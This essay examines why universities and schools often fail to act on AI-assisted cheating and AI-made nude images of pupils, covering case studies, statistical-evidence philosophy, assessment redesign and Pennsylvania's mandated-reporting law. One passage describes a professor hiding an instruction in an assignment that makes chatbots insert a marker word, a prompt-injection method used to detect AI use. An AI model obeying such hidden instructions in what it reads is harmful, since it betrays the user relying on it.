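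The University of East Anglia's record-keeping is just as hard to interpret. The university has refused more than once to count its AI cases, on the ground that the search would exceed the legal time limit. *Academic misconduct and misuse of artificial intelligence* (2025) is its reply to another request, which asked how many students it had found to have misused AI in 2022, 2023 and 2024. The university gave the same reason, but it offered to answer most of the other questions and to say how many students it had suspended or expelled for plagiarism and collusion, so it was not withholding everything. It may not record AI cases separately simply because its plagiarism category is older than the problem. But staff could tick a box for AI on the form for new cases in seconds. If the university still doesn't add one after repeated requests for the number, it becomes less believable that nobody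 had thought of it.

### How many suspect misuse and how many report it

Many academics in the United States say they have encountered AI misuse. Watson and Rainie, in *The AI Challenge*, surveyed 1,057 of them in late 2025. A third had dealt with a lot of AI integrity cases in their own courses and another 40 per cent with at least a few, while 78 per cent thought that cheating on their campus had increased. The sample came from people known to the association that ran the survey, so the percentages may not hold for American academics in general. The College Board (2026), which runs the SAT admissions test, surveyed more than 3,000 academics, and 74 per cent said that students were using AI to write essays, though some courses allow this. These figures don't measure how often academics formally report misuse.

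A much smaller survey, The Citadel's *Faculty Survey on the Use and Misuse of Generative Artificial Intelligence (GAI)* (2025), comes from a military college in South Carolina whose honour code forbids cadets to lie, cheat or steal, or to tolerate those who do. In November 2023 the college's provost announced that handing in AI work without permission broke the code. In April 2025 a committee sent a questionnaire to 339 academics, and 190 replied. Asked how often they saw work they suspected of unauthorised AI use, they most commonly answered one to five times a semester. Only ten of the 190, about 5 per cent, had ever referred a student to the Honor Committee over AI.

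The college's own records show 29 such referrals in two years. If only half of the respondents had each suspected one piece of work per semester, they would have had 380 suspicions in that time, about 13 for every referral. This is a rough guess, and a suspicion is not proof. It also leaves out any action lecturers took themselves. The penalty they most often chose was a lower mark for the assignment.

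Most referrals did not lead to a finding against the student. Of the 29 cases, two were never investigated, the committee's vice chair investigated and dismissed 13, and 14 went to trial. Ten of the trials ended in a finding against the student. Two of those students resigned from the college and eight went through "honor remediation". A lecturer could therefore expect about a one-in-three chance that a referral would lead to a finding, which makes the time spent on it harder to justify.

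Ten academics had referred a student, and none of them was an untenured academic on the tenure track. Fear for their jobs could explain why that group made no referrals, since they have the most to lose from a complaint. But the group had only 26 respondents, who also reported seeing less suspected misuse than their colleagues. If tenure made no difference, there would still be roughly a one-in-five chance that all ten would come from the other groups.

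The questionnaire did not ask people why they had never referred anyone. It did ask the ten who had about the outcome, and four were dissatisfied. One complained that the committee had rejected both Turnitin's result and the lecturer's professional judgment, and another wrote that "the school cannot afford to kick students out". In other comments, academics asked what would count as proof, or said they felt completely on their own. Research on plagiarism, some of it much older than ChatGPT, lists similar difficulties: workload, the burden of proof, weak support from the institution and fear for one's job.

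### Instructors at Fraser Valley

Two unnamed instructors at the University of the Fraser Valley in Canada described such pressures to the newsletter Fraser Valley Current (2024). They said the university had largely left lecturers to deal with AI cheating themselves. Its new misconduct policy referred to AI only indirectly, in a rule on technology in exams. One instructor said academics known for rigour attract fewer students, and those with too few may have to teach extra classes. The other said most colleagues are lenient because "it is now too much work to prosecute cases". They pursue one or two as a deterrent, which this instructor thought had little effect.

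James Mandigo, the university's vice-president for academics, replied that ignoring misconduct would go against its values, and that lecturers grade without regard to their own personal circumstances. The university had investigated 407 misconduct cases of all kinds in 2023/24, 54 per cent more than the year before, and instructors had mentioned AI in 90 of their reports. The newsletter called this a surge in cheating, although better enforcement could explain part of the rise. Linda Kaastra, who teaches there on short-term contracts and gave her name, said she had zero tolerance for AI tools. If the cost argument is right, someone in her position should be among the most reluctant to take a hard line.

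### The F that became a D

Emir Phillips, a business-law professor, has described a case at a public university in the Midwest in which someone changed an F that Phillips had given to a D, a passing grade. The student had submitted a final exam written almost entirely by AI. Phillips discovered the change in the online gradebook and, after complaining, was told that the system was working as intended.

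Elsewhere, Phillips (2025) names Lincoln University, a public institution in Missouri, in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, a request for the US Supreme Court to hear a lawsuit about grades there. According to the petition, Phillips found plagiarism and other misconduct in a 2024–25 course, notified the students, documented the evidence and failed them, as the university's handbook allowed. Administrators then moved the matter to the student conduct office, where staff replaced the grades without consulting Phillips. The petition's statement of facts does not mention AI, so the F that became a D may not be one of these grades.

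Legal Insurrection's *Lincoln University Prof Claims School Changed His Students’ Grades Without Asking* (2025) reprints part of a Kansas City Star article by Phillips. Phillips says that a review by the faculty's governing body found that the teaching staff had followed procedure and respected the students' rights. After objecting to the grade changes, Phillips was on administrative leave and others were teaching the courses.

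Lincoln University (2025) called the allegations unfounded. It said that students can appeal their grades through a process in which both they and their lecturers may present evidence, and that the courts had dismissed several of Phillips's lawsuits, "showing no wrongdoing by the University". The dismissals do not settle what happened. By Phillips's account, the trial judge held that a professor has no constitutional right to insist on a particular grade, which the judge could do without deciding whether the university had treated the students' cases properly. In a companion case about a hiring decision, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri explained in its *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss* (2025) that a court ruling on such a motion must take the plaintiff's factual claims as true. An appeals court upheld both dismissals in November 2025. In Lincoln University's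 *Waiver* (2026), its lawyer declined to answer the petition unless the Supreme Court asked for a response, which is a common step.

The lawsuit is better evidence about legal risk than about Lincoln's motives. Orion Newby, the student at Adelphi, persuaded a court to examine how the university had reached its finding and to annul it, but Phillips could not get a court to examine how a university had reversed one. If these cases are typical, a university that fears lawsuits has more reason to worry about students than about lecturers.

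### Fee income in Australia

The most direct allegations about money come from Australia. *International student corruption in plain sight* (2024), a post on the economics blog MacroBusiness, quotes a Guardian investigation in which academics said they were under pressure to pass hundreds of students suspected of plagiarism and other cheating so that their universities would keep the revenue.

Several submissions to the Senate inquiry made similar claims. One academic gave failing grades to two assignments that copied directly from the course textbook, but the university changed the grades to passes and reprimanded the academic for not giving "educative feedback". A tutor at the Australian National University said that many students had misused AI in online exams, and that tutors had to pass them despite clear evidence. Another academic wrote that managers care only about enrolment, so they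 ignore obvious misconduct provided the student "can plant a shred of doubt".

The Senate committee recorded these statements as evidence from participants and did not investigate the individual cases. The textbook case is the strongest, because anyone could have compared the assignments with the book. But it did not involve AI, and it is unclear from the account whether the students were paying international fees. MacroBusiness' *It's official* (2025) includes a denial from Luke Sheehy, the head of Universities Australia, who said that the country's universities maintain high standards. *AI cheating isn't breaking universities, but old-school assessment might* (Roberts, 2026) reports CQUniversity professor Ken Purnell's view that claims of widespread AI cheating are overstated.

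### Self-interest or honest doubt?

Insider accounts usually give one side of a dispute, and the other side can change how a case looks. Academica's *Former BrandonU instructor alleges widespread AI cheating in course* describes allegations by Matt MacDonald, who taught at Brandon University in Canada on a four-month contract. He alleged that more than half of the students in a course had used AI to cheat, and he reported 15 cases. The university kept investigating them after his contract ended, when it could easily have dropped them. It agreed with MacDonald about some cases and disagreed about others, over either the allegation or the penalty. MacDonald might see each disagreement as a refusal to act.

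Honest doubt would often lead to the same inaction. Many universities now refuse, for good reasons, to treat a Turnitin score as sufficient proof, although the Citadel respondent thought it should have been enough. Academics also disagree about what counts as misuse. In Watson and Rainie's survey, 52 per cent said that a student who writes a paper from a detailed AI-generated outline is cheating, while the rest called it legitimate or were not sure. At The Citadel, 13 per cent of respondents did not think that unauthorised AI use broke the honour code, more than a year after the provost had announced that it did. Lecturers who do not report a student may be lazy or afraid, but they may also doubt that their colleagues would see an offence.

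Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing cases in which the evidence is equally strong but acting would harm the institution to different degrees. For example, they could check whether a university drops more cases when the student has a lawyer, is about to graduate or pays higher fees. Honest doubt about the evidence would not explain such a pattern. Comparisons involving international students need care, because a university may sincerely believe that detectors misjudge their English. Researchers could avoid that problem by using cases that rest on invented references or text copied from a known source.

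It would also help to see how often institutions act as the evidence gets stronger. If doubt holds them back, they should act on nearly every case in which little doubt remains. If they still drop many of those cases, cost is the likelier reason, because an official whose share of *M* is smaller than *C* will not act even when certain.

A university could test whether the burden of handling misconduct cases deters lecturers from referring them by paying markers for the hours they spend on cases, or giving the work to a central team, in some departments but not others. If referrals rose only in those departments, and panels upheld the same proportion of them, then the burden had been deterring lecturers from referring sound cases. If panels rejected most of the extra referrals, the lecturers had probably been right to hold back.

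A simpler sign of avoidance is whether an institution tries to resolve its doubts. Someone who honestly doesn't know whether a student cheated has a reason to ask for drafts or hold an interview, so doing neither may suggest that they want to avoid the matter. By this measure the Honor Committee at The Citadel does fairly well, since 27 of the 29 referrals led to at least an investigation. If people there avoid acting because of the trouble it would bring them, they probably do so earlier, when a lecturer decides whether to refer a suspicious essay.

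## The case for changing the task instead of pursuing offenders

A university that sets tasks that are hard to cheat on depends less on people's willingness to report cheating. A chatbot is of little use to students when they sit an exam in a supervised room without their phones, or explain their essays aloud to a tutor. Many assessment researchers would rather put effort into designing such tasks than into misconduct cases, especially where misuse is common and hard to attribute to individuals.

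A purely selfish student will misuse AI whenever the gain, *G*, is greater than *qS*, where *q* is the probability of being caught and punished and *S* is the size of the penalty. Pursuing offenders raises *q*, while changing the task lowers *G*. At The Citadel, by a rough estimate, 380 suspicions in two years led to ten findings, so *q* was under 3 per cent even for work already under suspicion. To deter a selfish student at that rate, the penalty would have to be 38 times as large as the gain. The college could raise *q* by reporting more cases, but it would have to prove each one, whereas a supervised exam lowers *G* for every student at once.

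Australia's higher education regulator, the Tertiary Education Quality and Standards Agency (TEQSA), favours this approach. Its guidance *Assessment reform for the age of artificial intelligence* (2023), written by assessment researchers, advises universities to use several kinds of assessment and to put secure ones at the points in a degree where they most need to know what a student can do. In *Enacting assessment reform in a time of artificial intelligence* (2025), TEQSA treats AI use in unsupervised work as practically impossible to detect with certainty. It gives universities three options: plan secure assessment across a whole degree, secure some assessment in every unit, or combine the two. Planning across a degree should need fewer supervised tasks, but lecturers in different units have to agree on who will set them.

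In *Talk is cheap* (2025), Thomas Corbin, Phillip Dawson and Danny Liu distinguish discursive changes, which alter only what a lecturer tells students, from structural changes, which alter the task. Some universities make a discursive change by labelling assignments red, amber or green to show how much AI students may use. Drivers stop at a red traffic light partly because of cameras and police, but a student can ignore the red label on a take-home essay with little risk. A structural change would have the student write the essay in class or discuss each draft with a tutor. In a 2026 survey described by Every Learner Everywhere, an American network that promotes digital learning, most students who used AI said that a ban would not stop them in most cases.

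Ken Purnell, the CQUniversity professor who thinks claims of widespread AI cheating are overstated, still calls bans "largely unenforceable". According to Roberts, Purnell wants staged assignments, in-class components and tasks that show how students think. So a university can agree that assessments should be redesigned without first knowing how many of its students cheat.

Some evidence suggests that marks for unsupervised work already measure learning less well than they did. The Decoder's *Grades dropped from 96 to 48 percent* describes a study from the University of California, Berkeley, of more than 500,000 grades at a large Texas university. In courses heavy on writing and programming, the share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points after ChatGPT came out, mainly because of unsupervised homework. A study of more than 26,000 Chinese secondary school students found that six months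 after they started using AI, their homework scores had risen by 18 per cent and their exam scores had fallen by 20 per cent. Neither result shows how much of the AI use broke a rule. But if homework marks rise while exam marks fall, the homework is a poor measure of learning whether or not anyone cheated.

### Serrano's midterm at Brown

In spring 2026 Roberto Serrano, an economist at Brown University in Rhode Island, set a take-home midterm in an advanced course on welfare economics. A gunman had killed two students and wounded nine at Brown the previous December, and Serrano wanted to spare traumatised students a classroom exam. Students had almost unlimited time but could not consult outside sources. The course had never attracted more than about 30 students, but this time 86 enrolled. Serrano thinks the promise of take-home exams drew them.

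Gioino (2026) reports in *'Humanity has chosen to become idiots'* that 40 of the 86 students got full marks on 5 March, although Serrano had made the exam harder than usual. When the graders gave ChatGPT the questions, it answered one with a convoluted argument where a short, direct proof would do, and the same argument appeared in dozens of students' exams. Serrano also told The Brown Daily Herald that people who often studied together had handed in "absolutely identical" answers and lost points on the same questions (*After AI cheating concerns, economics professors see in-person exams as a path*).

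Serrano did not accuse anyone individually. The class learned that the final would now be in person, and that only the final would count unless its marks were distributed much like the midterm's. In the end, 27 students did not take the final. Gioino says that all 27 dropped the course, but Inside Higher Ed, quoted in Why Evolution Is True's *AI leads to massive cheating at Brown* (2026), says that 18 dropped it and nine skipped the final. Of the 27, 22 (81 per cent) had full marks on the midterm, compared with 18 of the 59 who stayed (31 per cent).

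| | Earlier years | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Students enrolled | Up to about 30 | 86 |
| Midterm average | 65 to 80 | 96 (take-home) |
| Final average | Never below 65 | 48.6 (in person) |

Duke Kunshan University's newsletter *AI × Learning* (2026), which charted the case, gives the lowest earlier average for the final. Nineteen of the 59 students failed. Three scored zero, and only two came within 10 per cent of their midterm mark, according to Tom's Hardware's *Professor suspected AI-powered cheating on take-home midterms, makes finals in-person*. Serrano then voided the midterm and, The Decoder reports, made the final worth 80 per cent of the course grade.

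Serrano calls the evidence of fraud "overwhelming", and Pascual (2026), in *Professor denounces mass AI fraud on an exam at Brown University*, puts the number who cheated at 50 or more. Widespread cheating is easily the best explanation of the midterm results. A class that had nearly tripled in size should have done worse on a harder exam, but it did far better. The final is a less reliable guide to how many students cheated. Take-home exams probably attracted weaker students, who would have lowered the average even if no one had cheated, and some students may have studied less because they expected to take the final at home. Students also had only three hours, and some were frightened of classrooms. That fear might explain why a student left, but not why so many of those who left had full marks.

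### How Brown responded

According to Gioino, Serrano sent the evidence to the dean of the college and the provost, and neither replied at first. After Serrano went to the Academic Code Committee, which judges misconduct cases, a note arrived calling the episode "a wake-up call". Gioino says the provost never replied, while Pascual says it was the president. According to Inside Higher Ed, Serrano sent the committee the scores in May and heard nothing until after going public in late June. The committee then asked, through the head of Serrano's department, for a separate complaint against each suspected student, with copies of their exams, a request Serrano called "ridiculous".

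Brown spokesperson Brian Clark said the procedure is the same for one student or several. He said that several academic leaders had explained to Serrano how to make the allegations formally, but that Serrano had not supplied the necessary details. *An Ivy League professor suspected AI cheating* (Svrluga, 2026) reported in mid-July that the university was looking into the case. Serrano suspects that Brown gives students the benefit of the doubt because some come from families that donate generously, though the exam scores cannot show whether that is true.

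The committee was right to ask for individual complaints if it meant to punish anyone, since it cannot find a whole class guilty. The exams would have provided some initial evidence, because a panel could ask each student who used the contrived proof to explain it. But the request put most of the work on Serrano. If each case took ten hours of staff time, 50 cases would take 500 hours. The need for individual evidence does not explain why senior staff took so long to reply. They could have supported the change to the final, or checked other take-home exams for similar results, without a complaint against any student.

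In July, Brown University published the *Generative AI in Teaching and Learning (GAITL) Committee Final Report and Recommendations* (2026), by a committee that had been studying AI in teaching since early 2025. The report suggests that lecturers "de-emphasize punishment", partly because nobody can check for AI use with complete accuracy. It also notes that the existing academic code urges lecturers to avoid procedures that make unauthorised help easy to get. Serrano's take-home exam was kind, but by that standard it was a mistake.

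In Brown University's *Q&A* (August 2026), Michael Littman, the associate provost for AI, said that more than half of the nearly 3,000 syllabi the committee examined did not mention AI use. He thought it very difficult to hold students to an unstated standard. That is a fair defence for students in many courses, but not in Serrano's, where the midterm was closed-book and students had signed an integrity pledge.

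### Shelley's final at Western

On 24 April 2026, 288 students took the final exam in a health-care law course at Western University in Ontario. Their professor, Jacob Shelley, is convinced that most of them used AI, according to CP24's *Professor rejects exam results amid AI cheating allegations at Western University* (2026). Students had told him that they could not compete without such shortcuts. The exam was closed-book, online and worth 30 per cent of the final mark. Shelley had decided against proctoring software, which monitors students through their computers, because he believed it does not prevent cheating. On the multiple-choice part, 8 per cent of the class got full marks and 55 per cent scored over 90, results unlike any Shelley had seen in 20 years of teaching.

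Shelley wanted to leave the exam out of students' final marks. The Cheat Sheet's *How to Do Academic Integrity Wrong, Courtesy of Western University in Canada*, which quotes much of broadcaster CTV's original report, says administrators told Shelley to count it. Shelley refused, and the university counted the multiple-choice part anyway. Western said it investigates suspected cheating "when there is some kind of tangible evidence", and that Shelley had not shared any. Shelley concluded that the university cared more about giving students the marks they had paid for.

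The evidence was weaker than at Brown because there was no supervised exam to compare the scores with. High marks on multiple-choice questions might also mean that students had looked at their notes, or that the questions were too easy. But the question was whether the marks still measured what students knew about health-care law. A university needs tangible evidence against individuals before it punishes them, and Shelley was not asking it to punish anyone.

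Western could have made the better argument that honest students had prepared for an exam worth 30 per cent of their mark, and that discarding it would take that credit away without warning. A supervised resit would have met this objection, but it would have been hard to arrange for 288 students at the end of term. The Cheat Sheet, a harsh critic of the university, also blames Shelley for leaving the exam unsupervised.

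### The gatecrasher paradox

If exactly 50 of Serrano's 86 students cheated, each student is 58 per cent likely to be guilty, judging by the class-wide figure alone. A panel that punished the whole class on that basis would punish 36 innocent students.

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen described the same problem in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977), using the example of a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, only 499 of whom paid. There are no tickets or witnesses, and the organisers sue one spectator for the price of admission. The chance that this person did not pay is 501 in 1,000, so on the civil standard the organisers should win. They could then sue the other 999 on the same evidence and collect 1,000 payments when only 501 people owed them money. Almost everyone thinks they should lose even the first case. Cohen concluded that the legal standard of proof is not a matter of mathematical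 probability.

Courts have often agreed that such evidence is not enough. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), a driver said that a bus had forced her off the road at night. The main evidence that the bus belonged to the defendant was that no other company had a licence to run a regular service on that street. Massachusetts's highest court held that this did not prove the bus was the defendant's, even if the odds favoured it.

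One way to resolve the paradox without giving up on probability is to ask why the organisers have no better evidence. David Kaye, a legal scholar, argued in *The Paradox of the Gatecrasher and Other Stories* (1979) that a court may count the absence of evidence against a party that could have produced it. This fits Brown quite well. Serrano had the exams and could have submitted them, so a panel would have been right not to rely on the averages alone. But the argument doesn't help where no better evidence exists, as may have been the case with the multiple-choice answers at Western.

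Judith Jarvis Thomson, in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986), required a causal connection between the evidence and what the accused person did. If a student copied the contrived proof from ChatGPT, the copying explains why the proof is in that student's exam. The copying does little to explain the class average, which would have been almost the same without that student. An honest student might have thought of the same proof, so a panel that relied on it could still be wrong, but the panel would at least be judging the student's own work.

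David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher gave a more practical reason in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012). They observed that statistical evidence against a person would be the same if that person were innocent, so a rule that punishes people on such evidence gives them little reason to behave well. In a class of 86, one student's choice changes the rate of cheating by only 1.2 percentage points. If the university punished everyone whenever a majority cheated, a student who expected 50 classmates to cheat would expect to be punished either way, and might as well cheat too.

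Others doubt that statistical evidence differs in kind from other evidence. Frederick Schauer argued in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that all evidence is probabilistic, including an eyewitness's identification of a suspect. On this view, punishing a whole class in which 60 per cent cheated is wrong only because a 40 per cent error rate is far too high. If 99 per cent had cheated, punishing everyone would produce fewer mistakes than many ordinary hearings do. A university that accepted this would still need to know the true rate, and score distributions seldom show it that precisely. It would also have to tell the honest 1 per cent that they could have done nothing to avoid punishment.

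Evidence can sometimes identify individual cheaters even when almost everyone has cheated. OECD's *Mississippi Professor Uncovers Widespread Student Cheating via AI Detection Trick* (2026) reports that Jason Gibson, a professor at Alcorn State University, hid an instruction in a midterm assignment that led chatbots to include the word "Madagascar" in their answers. The trick exposed 32 of 35 students. If Gibson had known only that 91 per cent of the class had cheated, punishing everyone would have wronged three students. The method could still wrongly implicate a blind student whose screen reader reads the hidden instruction aloud, and it will stop working once students know to look for hidden instructions.

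The opposite mistake is to treat suspicion about a class as proof against each student in it. In 2023, a Texas A&M professor accused an entire class of using ChatGPT on final assignments. Most of the students were later cleared, according to Fortune (2023).

### Remedies that do not require a culprit

A mark estimates what a student has learned. If an exam no longer gives a good estimate, a university can discard the result without deciding who cheated. It only has to show that the exam failed as a measurement, and class-wide evidence is well suited to showing that.

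| Remedy | What the university must show | What an honest student may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Zero, suspension or expulsion | This student broke a rule | A mark, a degree or a career |
| Voiding the exam | The marks are unreliable | A good mark |
| Supervised resit for everyone | The marks are unreliable | Time, and perhaps a lucky result |
| More weight on a supervised final | The earlier marks are unreliable | More from one bad day |

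Voiding only suspiciously high marks can spare most honest students but still penalise the best ones. Suppose that 60 of 100 students cheat and all of them score over 90, as do four of the 40 honest students. If the lecturer voids those 64 marks, four honest students lose marks they earned. A resit for everyone gives those four a chance to earn them again.

These remedies can still act as punishments. If a student loses a scholarship because the university voided an exam, the lack of an accusation doesn't reduce the harm. The remedy is fairer if it applies to the whole class, if students know about it in advance and if they have another chance to show what they know. Serrano's plan did well on all three. Svrluga reports that the student with the highest mark on the final, a 95, had also scored 95 on the midterm, so losing the midterm probably did that student no harm. Shelley's students would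 not have had another chance to show what they knew.

### Objections to relying on redesign

Secure assessment costs money. Giving each of Shelley's 288 students a 20-minute oral exam with one examiner would take 96 hours, about as long as pursuing ten misconduct cases at ten hours each. Oral exams would therefore save staff time only if the university would otherwise pursue more than about ten students, or 3.5 per cent of the class. A written exam in a hall costs much less to supervise. But a university that pursues hardly anyone saves little by redesigning its assessments, so the new exams just add expense. Western recorded 11 cases of AI cheating in 2024 among some 42,000 students, according to The Cheat Sheet. An institution that avoids misconduct cases because of the cost may well avoid redesign for the same reason.

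Some abilities are also hard to test in a supervised room. Serrano valued take-home exams because they gave students time to attempt harder problems, and nobody can research and write a term paper in three hours. Serrano will no longer set take-home exams or count homework towards the final grade. That removes the gain from using AI on homework, but also one reason to do the homework. The law professor Matthew Sag sees little hope of keeping take-home exams secure. In *AI, Accommodations, and Assessment Integrity*, Sag is certain of being able to ace any exam on legal doctrine in 24 hours with the course materials and the AI coding tool Claude Code, "while learning close to nothing".

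Changes to assessment can also exclude students with disabilities. Timed exams are harder for many people with anxiety or learning disabilities. CBC, Canada's public broadcaster, quotes one person on how hard it is to accommodate everyone and still find assessments that have value. Serrano's midterm was meant to accommodate students who were afraid of classrooms. A university can keep an exam secure while offering extra time, a separate room or a computer without internet access, but this requires more staff and rooms. Letting some students work at home gives them an easy chance to cheat and leaves the honest ones under suspicion.

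Students on remote courses may live hundreds of miles from an exam hall. Their university can pay for places at local test centres, hold oral exams by video or use proctoring software. Not everyone trusts proctoring software, and it has raised legal problems. In 2022 a federal court in Ohio held that Cleveland State University had violated a student's constitutional rights by requiring a webcam scan of the student's bedroom before a remote test.

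Supervision doesn't remove the need for detection. In Times Higher Education's *In-person classes aren’t safe from the AI cheating boom* (2026), a professor was surprised by how easily students could cheat on class participation and some exams. Students can now buy calculators and glasses with built-in cameras and AI. Someone still has to notice and report these devices, although it is far easier to prove that a student used camera glasses than to prove who wrote an essay. Princeton University's faculty voted in May 2026 to put a proctor in every exam room, ending a 133-year-old system under which professors left the room and relied on students to report each other.

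Finally, a new exam next year does not change the marks students have already received. At Brown, the students who dropped the course lost any credit for it, but no panel has ruled against them. At Western, anyone who cheated on the multiple-choice questions kept the marks, while honest classmates may look worse by comparison. The blog Why Evolution Is True criticises the biologist P. Z. Myers for similar leniency. Myers saw scores rise sharply in online exams during the pandemic but did not punish the students, saying it was impossible to blame them for taking advantage of the system. The blog interprets this as telling students they may cheat if they can get away with it.

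Serrano supports redesign but also wants universities to "be prepared to implement consequences" when their safeguards fail. A university can void an exam for the whole class and also charge the few students whose own answers show they cheated. If it only changes the exam, a student who cheated has no first offence on record and can cheat again in the next course that still sets take-home work. Secure exams later in the degree may reveal how little that student has learned, but they come too late for anyone who has already graduated.

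## The case for a legal duty to act, and how it has worked in schools

Supervised exams do not stop a pupil from using AI at home to make nude pictures of classmates. The victims of this misuse are identifiable, and the harm can grow as long as the images circulate. People who favour a legal duty to act argue that schools should not get to decide whether to tell the authorities, because they have reasons to keep quiet. A scandal brings angry parents, lawyers and journalists, while most of the harm from silence falls on the girls in the pictures. Some US states apply similar reasoning to therapists, who must act if a patient seriously threatens someone.

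These people usually want a duty to report, which requires much less of a school than a duty to punish. A teacher who reports a suspicion has not found anyone guilty. Police or child-protection staff investigate, and the police, unlike a school, can obtain a warrant to search a phone or demand records from the company behind an app. Someone who favours restraint in misconduct hearings could therefore support a duty to report suspicions based on fairly weak evidence, provided that whoever receives the reports investigates them properly.

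### How mandated reporting works

Every US state has a law that requires certain people to report suspected child abuse. In Pennsylvania these "mandated reporters" include teachers and doctors. They must report as soon as they have "reasonable cause to suspect" abuse, a much lower standard than "more likely than not". They call ChildLine, the state's child abuse hotline, or file a report online. A mandated reporter who wilfully fails to report commits a crime, normally a misdemeanour punishable by up to two years in prison. The law also protects good-faith reporters from lawsuits, which removes a common reason for keeping quiet.

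The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *House Bill No. 2474* (2026), a bill to amend the reporting law, includes wording that requires a teacher to report first and tell the head of the school afterwards. Obstructing the investigation that follows can be a crime. In the Daily Nous letter, by contrast, administrators could stop a case by refusing to let it go to a hearing.

The effect of such a law on a purely self-interested school depends on enforcement. Without a law, such a school acts only if *pM*, the expected harm to itself from a missed offence, is greater than *C*, the cost of dealing with the case. Now add a penalty *F* for staying silent, and let *r* be the chance that someone discovers the silence and imposes the penalty. If this happens only when the abuse was real, the school should report when

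*p*(*M* + *rF*) > *C*.

Suppose *M* is 0.1, *C* is 0.5 and *F* is 20. Without the law, the school would never act. If *r* is 1 per cent, it still never reports. If *r* is 5 per cent, it reports once it is about 45 per cent sure, and if *r* is 50 per cent, it reports at about 5 per cent. A law that nobody enforces therefore changes nothing, while strict enforcement can produce reports that are wrong up to 19 times in 20. Many teachers would report whatever the penalty, because they want to protect the child.

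Until recently, Pennsylvania's law also had a large gap, because it generally exempted harm that one child did to another, apart from a short list of sexual offences. The list included indecent exposure but not making or sharing sexual images, so a teacher had to report a pupil who exposed himself to a classmate but not one who made hundreds of fake nude pictures of classmates.

### Lancaster Country Day School

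In November 2023 a boy at Lancaster Country Day School, a private school in Pennsylvania, sent an AI-altered image to a group chat, apparently by mistake. Another pupil took the picture down and removed him from the chat. Someone then sent an anonymous tip to Safe2Say Something, the state's tip line for school safety. According to the Lancaster County District Attorney's Office, the tip named a pupil rumoured to have made AI-altered nude images of other pupils and shared them through Discord or other apps.

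The state attorney general's office, which runs the line, told the Associated Press that it forwards tips to police or schools for review and had done so in this case (Fortune, 2024). The school received the tip but did not call the police or ChildLine. In May 2024 it received more information about the same allegations, and on 4 June it reported them to ChildLine. It did not contact the police separately, and the criminal investigation began only after parents contacted them.

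The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Lancaster County teens who created AI nude images of classmates* (2026) reports that two boys kept making images until May 2024, so the school had about six months in which a report might have stopped them. Early counts found nearly 50 affected girls. Investigators eventually identified 60 victims, 48 of them pupils at the school and all but one under 18. They also recovered 347 images and videos from Discord's records. These totals do not show how many of the images or victims came after the tip.

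District Attorney Heather Adams decided not to charge the school's leaders, because the exemption for harm between children meant they had no legal duty to report. She urged legislators to change the law. State senator Tracy Pennycuick told the news site Public Source that the staff "are mandatory reporters, and they did not report". That is true, but under Adams's reading of the law they had not broken it.

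Nothing prevented the school from reporting voluntarily, though it could also point out that the tip described a rumour and that Pennsylvania's law defining such AI images as child sexual abuse material did not take effect until December 2024. The school did report voluntarily in June 2024, before that law took effect. Parents have sued the school, alleging that it enabled the abuse.

In March 2026 the two boys, by then 16, admitted 59 counts of sexual abuse of children. A judge gave each six months' probation and 60 hours of community service, and ordered $12,000 in restitution. They would have been 13 or 14 when the tip arrived. An early report might have protected some of the girls and spared the boys some of those charges.

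### Pennsylvania changes its law

The state Senate voted unanimously in November 2025 to close the gap, but its bill stalled in a House committee. Representative Nikki Rivera introduced House Bill 2474 in April 2026, and the House passed it unanimously the following week. Governor Josh Shapiro signed it in October. An opinion piece carried by News From The States had objected to the original bill's one-year delay before taking effect. The final version takes effect 90 days after signing, according to the radio station WHP 580's *New Law Tightens Reporting Rules After AI Child Porn Cases* (2026). The law will therefore take effect in January 2027, more than three years after the Lancaster tip.

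Pennsylvania's new law requires mandated reporters to tell ChildLine about all child sexual abuse material they learn of, including material made by a minor. The state's Department of Human Services must then forward the reports to the police. Altoona Mirror's *Pennsylvania law expands protections against AI abuse, hazing* (2026) reports that the law also makes hazing reportable, after a grand jury criticised football coaches at another school for failing to report it.

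Rivera told WHP 580 that there would be "no guesswork" about whether the child meant to do it or whether the image was real. The law does settle those questions, but it is less clear that it settles what to do about a rumour when no adult has seen an image, which was the question the Lancaster school faced. The bill as introduced required a report on "reasonable cause to suspect" that such material exists. A tip that names a pupil, an app and a kind of image probably meets that test, but a cautious administrator could argue that it does not.

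Staff elsewhere have been just as unsure of their duties. At Issaquah High School near Seattle, pupils used a web-based app in 2023 to "undress" photos of about seven underage classmates. 404 Media's *What Was She Supposed to Report?* draws on a police report that describes this as a possible sex crime against children and shows police frustration that administrators had tried to handle it internally. The school had put a staff member in charge of its investigation who was herself a victim of one of the fake images. One member of staff asked what she was supposed to report, which suggests confusion more than a cover-up, though a school that was unsure could have asked the police.

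### When schools did tell the police

In the Council Rock district, north of Philadelphia, boys told a middle school principal on 14 March 2025 that a classmate had made nude images of girls. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Radnor and Council Rock students made AI deepfakes of classmates* gives the parents' account of what followed. The principal met the accused boy and his father but did not call the police. On 17 March a girl told her mother about the images. The mother says that when she called the school, the principal told her there was a list of parents to contact and "I just have not gotten to it". Police told the parents that the school had contacted the department five days after the boys' report.

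The district would not discuss the timing. Its spokesperson, Andrea Mangold, said a police investigation "began promptly upon the district's notification" but did not say when that notification came. She added that privacy law limited what the district could share. The Pennsylvania House Democrats' press release *Bill protecting children from online victimization unanimously passes PA House* says the images in this case "went unreported to law enforcement", which goes further than even the parents' account.

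Radnor, another district in the Philadelphia suburbs, seems to have moved faster. On the evening of 2 December 2025, five first-year girls at Radnor High School heard that a classmate had made sexual videos of them. Their parents emailed the school the next morning. The district says it contacted the police and child welfare authorities the same day it spoke with the families.

What followed still angered the parents. On 16 January 2026 the district announced that the police investigation was over. It said a student had used an app to make photos of classmates "move and dance", and that no evidence shared with the police showed anything inappropriate. A week later the police announced that they had charged a juvenile with harassment after investigating possible "non-consensual sexualized imagery of numerous juveniles". The district replied that the police had helped write its message and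 that nobody had ever found the alleged images.

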